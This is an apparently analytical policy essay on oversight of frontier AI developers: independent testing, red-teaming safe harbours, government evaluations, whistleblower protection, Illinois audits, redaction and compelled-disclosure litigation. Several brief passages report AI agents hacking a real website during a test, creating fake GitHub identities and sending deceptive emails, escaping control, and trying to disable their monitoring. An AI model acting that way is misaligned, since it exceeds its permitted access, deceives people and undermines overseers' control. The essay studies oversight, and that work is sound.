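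Invited testers still find problems that developers have missed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a case Irregular found, in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake during an exercise involving a fictional company. The models hacked a real website that shared the company's name.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, but lets their own staff do it. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to using external evaluators unless, according to CSIS, the model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts. Industry groups complained that even with these exceptions, the Code went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, countered that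 companies should not "grade their own homework".

Both exceptions let the developer judge first whether it qualifies. Google, for example, at first relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro to cover the Deep Think upgrade. A company could also make it hard to find willing experts by offering them only three days for testing and a strict confidentiality agreement. The AI Office can challenge the developer's decision, and it is the only body discussed here that can evaluate a model against the developer's will.

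### Testing without permission

Researchers can test a developer's public product without an invitation. But developers' terms of service typically forbid users from getting around a model's safeguards, which a safety test may have to do. A company that objects can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Midjourney closed several accounts belonging to Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known movies.

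The risk of prosecution has fallen. The main American hacking law forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and some prosecutors had argued that this included breaking a website's terms. The US Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The department's policy covers only research into security flaws, so it might not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers.

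In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow rules on privacy and on reporting dangerous flaws. The technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for such tests. Because companies might favour friendly researchers, the paper suggested letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea.

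Some developers have opened programmes that pay outside researchers to test their models' safeguards. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous topics. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its ChatGPT agent's safeguards against biological misuse. Both companies selected the participants and decided what to test, and OpenAI required a confidentiality agreement. Neither programme would protect a researcher who wanted to check a company's published claims about bias or honesty.

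Bommasani and colleagues endorsed a safe harbour for outside evaluators in their advice to California, but SB 53 did not create one. The omission matters because uninvited researchers can test a model even if its developer would never have chosen them.

### Government testing in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified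 settings.

A month later, President Trump gave security agencies a larger role. His executive order of June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) requires a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

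Developers may feel pressure to cooperate even when cooperation is voluntary. According to CSIS, the government used export controls on June 12 to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market while Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen their security. Competitors that saw this happen have a good reason to cooperate.

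The public, meanwhile, can see less of the testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally but might no longer be able to share its findings. Senator Budd wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

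The White House also decided not to publish the framework that companies would follow under the order. It showed developers a draft at a meeting on August 4. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

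Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since a developer could train its model on them and attackers could learn from them. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that this does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It adds that unpublished results can't reassure anybody. A developer could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model, but readers would not know what the government had looked for or found.

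The centre's partners still publish some material. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports the release, using a new abbreviation, CAISSI, for the centre.

### Why Anthropic's model did not go to British testers

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model either. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that, according to the *Financial Times*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access.

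Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. British officials saw it as falling into line with the Trump administration, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

Evidence that emerged later that month supports this explanation but does not prove it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request concerned models released on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5, but a senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which would include Mythos 5.1. However, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos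 5.1, and Astra's system card includes tests by the institute. If the American policy already applied, it evidently did not rule out British testing altogether.

On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

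The institute is valuable partly because of what it publishes. In August, according to Axios, it disclosed that models under test had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had sent deceptive emails. The institute had to help GitHub remove what an agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. Testing can itself cause incidents, so government testers also need to report their own mistakes.

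### What employees can safely report

Employees can know about a problem before anyone thinks to test for it, but they may lose their jobs or their shares if they report it. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the reports.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations of the act. The Illinois General Assembly copied most of these rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to public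 health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might notice a problem. An engineer who maintains the company's network is probably not covered, even if she is the first to see a model escape. She would have to rely on general employment law, which in California protects people who report suspected legal violations. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered some contractors.

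One of the two kinds of report is also easier to justify than the other. An OpenAI safety employee who saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026 might have struggled to argue that this endangered more than 50 people. But if the company was not following its published framework, she could have reported that without showing any danger. Both states' acts protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not an employee who goes to a newspaper.

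New York's legislature removed whistleblower protection from the original RAISE Act bill. CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity, because such protection costs little and researchers widely regard it as effective. AI workers in New York still have some protection under the state's general labour law, which covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to set up an internal reporting channel or tell staff about their rights.

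European protection is broader. The EU's whistleblowing directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. An employer that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove it had another reason. However, most staff of the leading developers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send a confidential tip to the AI Office, but the directive probably won't help her if her employer fires her.

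Congress does not appear to have passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports about serious security weaknesses or dangers to the public even if no law had been broken. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. For now, federal protection depends on whether another law covers the concern, such as the securities rules that protect people who report fraud against investors.

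### The Illinois audit

California and New York both considered requiring outside checks on frontier developers, but neither kept the requirement. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text, according to CSIS. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Both laws now require developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors.

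Illinois kept its audit requirement despite fierce lobbying by technology companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies. For example, a company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer on January 1, 2029, and the requirement would apply from April 1.

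Under the Illinois act, the auditor has to judge whether the company substantially complied with the section on frameworks and model reports. That section requires the company to follow its own framework and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should be comparing the company's public claims with its records. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, and the audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in another section. The audits are therefore narrower than the "safety audits of frontier AI models" described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

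The act sets these terms:

- **Independence:** Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- **Competence:** The auditor must have experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models.
- **Access:** The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
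- **Report:** The auditor describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls, explains the method and discloses conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.
- **Publication:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

A company that skips the audit can face the act's usual penalties. Illinois lets a federal standard replace its own only if the federal standard requires equivalent independent audits.

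The state plays almost no part in the audit. It doesn't approve auditors or inspect their work. If it asks for the report, the company can redact trade secrets and some other material, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, so officials would at least know what to ask about.

### Would compulsory audits work?

An audit could settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. An auditor with the internal documents could probably find out in an afternoon whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers. The law firm Akerman notes more generally that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

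Critics of compulsory audits argue that nobody knows how to do them well yet. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI safety. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation. An auditor might confirm that a company tested for biological risk but have no agreed way to judge whether the test was good enough.

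This is a stronger objection to certifying that a model is safe than to checking whether a company kept its promises. An auditor can use records to check whether a test took place on the promised date, whatever the state of the science. But a company can easily pass such an audit if its promises are weak. A developer whose framework commits it to "consider appropriate mitigations" could pass by providing minutes of a meeting where they were considered, and the public might take that result as evidence that the model was safe.

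Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. It approved misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Illinois forbids some of the worst conflicts, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could lose much of its business if one client left.

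An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays auditors strongly affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

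Pollution is easier to measure twice than the quality of a safety decision, so the same approach might work less well for AI. Illinois could still copy the random assignment and the central fund without waiting for better science. It could collect the auditors' pay along with the fees it already charges large developers. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and his co-authors say that California will also need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. I think compliance audits are worth requiring now, but an auditor is a weak check on the truth of a developer's statements if the developer can drop it the next year.

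## What may developers keep secret?

Illinois developers must hire auditors, who can read documents that the public sees only in redacted form. Some redaction is sensible, such as removing a model's instructions for making a nerve agent. But developers withhold much more than that, and a good reason to withhold something from the public often doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator.

### Reasons for withholding information

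Trade secrecy is the broadest reason for withholding information. In California, information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken steps to keep it secret. A recipe for cleaning and mixing training data could qualify. The number of times a model escaped from a test probably wouldn't, because a competitor couldn't use that number to build a better model. A developer can reasonably refuse to publish a trade secret, because publication would destroy it, but the developer can share it with a regulator that must keep it confidential without losing the secret.

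Regulators can still leak developers' secrets. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Secrets can also leave with staff, because regulators and developers hire from the same small group of experts. Ziosi and colleagues note that, of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report about SB 53, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one is now at Anthropic and one is now at OpenAI. These risks justify limiting what a regulator copies and who may read the copies, but not withholding everything from the regulator.

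Limits on copying matter most for model weights. A detailed account of how a company guards them would help a thief, so the public version might only name the security standard and state whether outside experts managed to break in. A regulator needs to check the actual defences, but it should rarely keep its own copy of the weights, because every copy gives thieves another target. It can run its tests on the developer's computers instead.

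Information that would help somebody misuse a model should go to even fewer people. If testers find a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, the public should learn that the safeguards failed and whether the company has fixed them. A government biosecurity specialist needs to see the prompt itself, but an official who checks whether companies have published their frameworks doesn't. Developers could publish some of this information later, once the attacks no longer work, much as security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details.

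Test logs and incident reports may contain users' conversations. Protecting personal data usually justifies removing names from these records, but not concealing the incident itself. A privacy regulator may need the unredacted originals if, for example, a model has revealed someone's medical records.

Pending litigation is a weaker reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, so a developer's lawyers will understandably advise against publishing a list of sources. But the lawyers worry that people whose rights the company may have violated will find out, and those people have an especially good claim to know. The protection for legal advice doesn't cover the facts a company told its lawyers. In EU competition cases, the Commission can demand facts and documents but can't force a company to admit that it broke the law, and developers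 would probably get similar protection.

Tests can lose their value once they are public, because later models may memorise the answers. A developer can withhold the questions while publishing how many there were, who wrote them, how it graded the answers and what the model scored. It can release the questions when it retires the test. The risk of memorisation is no reason to hide a test from a regulator. A regulator that has written its own test may need to hide the questions from the developer.

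### Who could safely see what

Most of the information in dispute can be divided, so that different people see different parts of it. The table does this for three items:

| Information | Anyone | People with a particular need | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data sources | Kinds of source, major datasets and websites, collection dates | Copyright holders learn whether their own site or work was included | Full list of sources, their proportions, and what the developer filtered out |
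| Result of a dangerous-capability test | Score, comparison group, number of trials, threshold, and the company's decision | Vetted researchers see the questions and most transcripts | Everything, with weapons details only for cleared specialists |
| Number of safety incidents | The count, the definition of an incident, and how many runs the company searched | Victims learn at once what happened to them | Logs and a description of each incident |

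Training data is the hardest of the three to divide into what should be public and what may stay secret. Elon Musk's xAI argues in court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source, such as a private archive that nobody else had thought of buying, but less convincing for popular websites that every developer collects. How much of each source a developer uses and how it cleans the data are probably more useful to a competitor than the sources' names, and less important for the public to know.

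A regulator may also want to know what data a developer has removed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports public disclosure, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Without some information about the data, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. But a public list of the scientific papers it removed would show anyone planning an attack which papers to read. The developer could publicly name the fields it filtered and give the list of papers only to specialists.

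Suppose a developer tests a model by asking 40 people without scientific training to attempt a five-step laboratory procedure. The half who use the model complete four steps on average, while the half who use only the internet complete two. The developer can publish these averages, which show that the model makes a considerable difference, without revealing which step the people using the model still failed. An attacker could use that detail to work out where to look for other help, and the public doesn't need it to judge whether the company should have released the model.

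A count of incidents is the safest of the three to publish. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control is already public, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it. Companies may find such a count embarrassing or fear that it will lead to lawsuits, but neither makes it dangerous to publish. A description of how each agent escaped could help an attacker if the company hadn't yet closed the gaps, which would justify delaying publication by weeks or months.

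### Redaction under SB 53

California lets developers decide what to redact from the documents they publish. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify removing it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

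A developer that followed this rule well might write that it had removed two sentences naming a virus and a laboratory technique because they could help someone build a weapon. Readers could then judge whether the explanation was plausible. They would learn almost nothing from "We removed proprietary information", and a regulator could reasonably ask whether that statement satisfied the act.

No official has to approve a redaction, and the act doesn't require the company to send the unredacted version to the state. The attorney general would need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see it. If the invented developer from the earlier example published its model report on April 12, 2027, it could destroy the removed passages in April 2032. Investigators who started after that might find only the public version.

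Companies can also avoid the duty to explain redactions. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of risk assessments, and leaving an awkward result out of a summary is arguably not a redaction, so readers see no sign of the omission and get no explanation. An omission that made the summary misleading could still violate the act's ban on false or misleading statements, but someone would first have to discover it.

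California exempts the reports that developers and employees send to the state from its public records law in full, rather than just their sensitive passages. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read developers' summaries of risks from using their models internally. The office and the attorney general may share incident and employee reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act has no such provision for the internal-use summaries.

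Legislators justified the exemption by finding that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep a working attack secret, but not an old incident that the company has fully fixed.

### Confidentiality under the AI Act

The EU relies less on the developer's own judgement. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share it with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements.

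These rules restrict what the AI Office does with a secret after receiving it. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* applies them to documents that developers of general-purpose models supply, "including trade secrets", and the EU AI Act's *Article 55* does the same for the largest models. Since both articles provide for the Office to receive trade secrets, a developer can't refuse a request just by calling the information a trade secret. It could still argue that the Office doesn't need the information.

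The law is less clear when a member of the public wants something that the developer calls secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can impede the act's other transparency duties by claiming that a system's basic functions are proprietary. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) proposes that an independent authority decide such disputes. The company would have to prove its claim, the authority would record its reasons so that a court could review them, and the public would get as much of the information as possible.

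They take the idea from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025. An Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had found her a poor credit risk, and she asked the company behind the assessment to explain it. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret in such a case must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, and that the authority or court, not the company, weighs the person's rights against the company's.

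The case concerned personal data, so the court might not extend its ruling to a photographer who wants to know whether a developer used her pictures. But Margoni and King also argue that trade secret law fits structured know-how better than a mass of material collected from public websites. They criticise the EU's template for the public summary of training content because it leaves too many choices to developers.

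The proposal would give outsiders a way to challenge vague claims of secrecy, which neither the template nor SB 53's redaction rule does. It would also take a lot of work. If a thousand copyright holders disputed the same developer's claims, the AI Office would need to decide the disputes together.

### When a disclosure law compels speech

American developers can object to a disclosure law even if it reveals no secret. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from having to speak as well as from censorship. Courts test laws that compel speech in three main ways, and the choice of test often decides the case:

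| Test | What the state has to show |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service, is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and isn't unduly burdensome |

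The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this, because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding accurate facts about his services. The case concerned misleading advertising, but courts have since applied the test to disclosures with other purposes.

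California relied on *Zauderer* to defend a 2022 law that required large social media platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in them. The social network X sued. A trial judge applied the lenient test and refused to block the law, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision.

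The appeals judges held that the reports were not ordinary commercial speech, because deciding what counts as hate speech means taking a position on a political controversy, and the law made companies state that position. They therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail it. They suggested that California might have asked only whether a company moderated certain categories, without making it define them. California later agreed not to enforce the disputed sections.

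### California's training-data law

The same court is now considering AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024. It has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no minimum company size. The California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics, including:

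- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- what kinds of data they contain and how much, for which a general range is enough;
- whether they include personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

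An earlier version of the bill would have required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that legislators softened this requirement because a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. The firm adds that a single summary of all the datasets would arguably defeat the law's purpose.

Companies have mostly taken advantage of the softer wording. OpenAI sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's disclosure also names broad groups, and Anthropic has posted a disclosure too. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that an illustrator might learn a source and a collection period from such a summary, but the law doesn't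 expressly require a searchable list of works. She still couldn't tell whether a company had used one of her drawings.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on December 29, 2025, and posted its own disclosure the next day. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, wanted to help consumers "compare competing systems and services". xAI replied that the law gives its competitors a roadmap.

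On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the trade secret claim too general. In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, but it didn't allege that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI also argued that the law was vague, but the judge noted that it had used "dataset", a word it claimed was unclear, throughout its complaint.

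The free speech claim did better. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He did not accept that information about training data was useless to consumers, but he thought the evidence left open whether California had asked for more than it needed. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but to have the law suspended, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

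xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions could remain open whichever side wins it.

It is still unclear how much detail California will require. The state's lawyers say that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. But California has not ruled out enforcing the law against xAI, so the company can't be sure that its short disclosure is enough. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer what limits there are on the power to demand information. Very general summaries would reveal few secrets but give the public little information,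 while requiring more detail would strengthen xAI's objections.

The trade secret claim may be stronger for older models, because AB 2013 also covers systems released before September 2024, when developers learned of the law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation for revealing secrets it had promised to protect, but not secrets that a company submitted knowing the government might reveal them. The case only partly helps xAI, because California had not promised confidentiality to the developers of those older systems.

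Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on free speech could also endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in California and eight other western states, so judges in New York and Illinois could rule differently. California and its supporters want the lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that accurate information about commercial products deserves only lenient review, partly because a few large companies control what the public knows about AI.

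### Why facts are easier to require than opinions

A state has a better chance of defending a law that requires developers to report what happened in a test than one that requires them to say whether a model is dangerous. Two Ninth Circuit cases about health warnings illustrate this. In 2019 the court let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to warn that carrying a phone against the body might exceed federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. The warning was accurate whether or not the guidelines were sound. In 2023 the court blocked a cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because most regulators didn't agree that it causes cancer.

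A law that requires businesses to give their opinions can face strict scrutiny even if those opinions stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The reports were kept from the public, though the attorney general could request them. The court still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give their views on what might harm a child.

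An AI disclosure law would be easier to defend if it required developers to report how many times a model tried to disable its monitoring, in how many runs, and which version they tested. These facts could embarrass a developer, but reporting them would not force it to say anything it disputes. A law that made every developer state whether its model threatens humanity would be much harder to defend, because developers disagree about this and some regard the idea as fantasy.

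SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date and its score on a test. It also requires a framework describing how the company decides which abilities could be catastrophic, and that takes judgement. California could argue that SB 53 concerns the physical dangers of a company's own product, not its views on what other people should be allowed to post. This is a better argument than pointing out that developers choose their own thresholds and are free to write that the risk is tiny, because X was also free to choose its own definitions and still won.

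A law limited to facts falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires a company to justify its conduct as well as report it. A developer could publish its test results without explaining why it considered them good enough for release. Martino Lena's proposal would make developers give the principle behind each safety decision, so it would face a harder legal challenge in the United States than in the EU. An American regulator could still require the date of each decision, the names of the people who approved it and the evidence they had, and then question those people in an investigation.

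## Does compulsory disclosure change what companies do?

A state can require companies to disclose facts more easily than opinions, but disclosure improves safety only if somebody acts on it. The EU's duties for model developers began only in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so most of the evidence on whether people act on disclosures comes from restaurants, mines and factories. Compulsory disclosure sometimes changed what companies did in those industries, although one of the most celebrated successes now looks doubtful. Researchers have begun to measure changes in AI companies' documents, but not yet in their conduct.

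### From a published fact to a safer product

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 disclosure policies, 15 of them American. They use the term "targeted transparency" for laws that make companies or public bodies publish specific facts for a specific purpose, such as preventing injuries. These laws work through a chain of four steps:

1. People who could use the information notice and understand it.
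2. They act on it, for example by buying from somebody else.
3. The company notices what they did and works out why.
4. The company changes its product or conduct in the way lawmakers wanted.

A disclosure law can change people's behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read a nutrition label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The label has changed what they buy without reducing heart disease.

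People tend to use information that is valuable to them, easy to understand and available when they make a decision. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions, but the data sheets that American employers must provide about hazardous chemicals do not. One study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the information in the sheets.

For AI, this process could fail at any step. Few people choosing a chatbot will read a long technical system card. Those who do may have no better alternative, because most developers train their models on as much of the internet as possible (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). A developer that loses subscribers can't easily tell whether they left because of a safety report, the price or a better competitor. Even a developer that understands the complaint may find it cheaper to improve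 the report than the model.

Customers also have little reason to act on the most severe risks. A diner who ignores a bad hygiene grade may get food poisoning, but a business that buys a model capable of helping terrorists bears only a tiny share of the danger. Disclosure about catastrophic risk is therefore more like disclosure about pollution, where pressure has to come from neighbours, officials and the press.

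Disclosure can also come too late to influence a decision. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure, but Fung and colleagues find that workers' reactions have almost no influence because the company made its decision long before. SB 53 lets a developer publish its model report on the day of release, when outsiders can no longer influence the decision to release the model. They can still influence later releases, and a company that expects criticism may act before it comes. Weil, Graham and Fung note in *Targeting Transparency* (2013) that some chemical companies reduced their toxic pollution before the public or the press had responded to the disclosed figures.

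### Restaurants, mines and factories

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. It also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that grading had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent.

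Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health benefit in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and adding records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. They found the same apparent improvement in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

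The higher inspection scores are harder to dismiss, but they could reflect more generous inspectors as well as cleaner kitchens. An AI law could also get credit it doesn't deserve. If agents escape from tests less often in 2027 than they did in the summer of 2026, part of the fall might be due to 2026 having been an unusually bad year. SB 53 also has no close equivalent to the grades, because developers describe their own safety work without an inspector or a common scale.

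The evidence from mines is more encouraging. Since 2010, American companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their mines' safety records. These records were already public on a government website, so the law changed only where they appeared. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared mines owned by these companies with other mines. Relative to the other mines, safety citations fell about 11 percent and injuries about 13 percent. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies changed how they worked as well as how they kept records.

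The study suggests that AI developers might change what they do if they had to report safety information to investors, even information that was already public. Google, Meta and Microsoft, for instance, could report in their annual filings how often their models had escaped from tests. But mines have federal inspectors and a common definition of a reportable injury, while AI developers each decide what counts as a loss of control. Investors may also care less about an AI incident at Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, than about an accident at a mining company.

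The US Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to supply their own figures for how much of each listed chemical they release, but it does not limit how much they release. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

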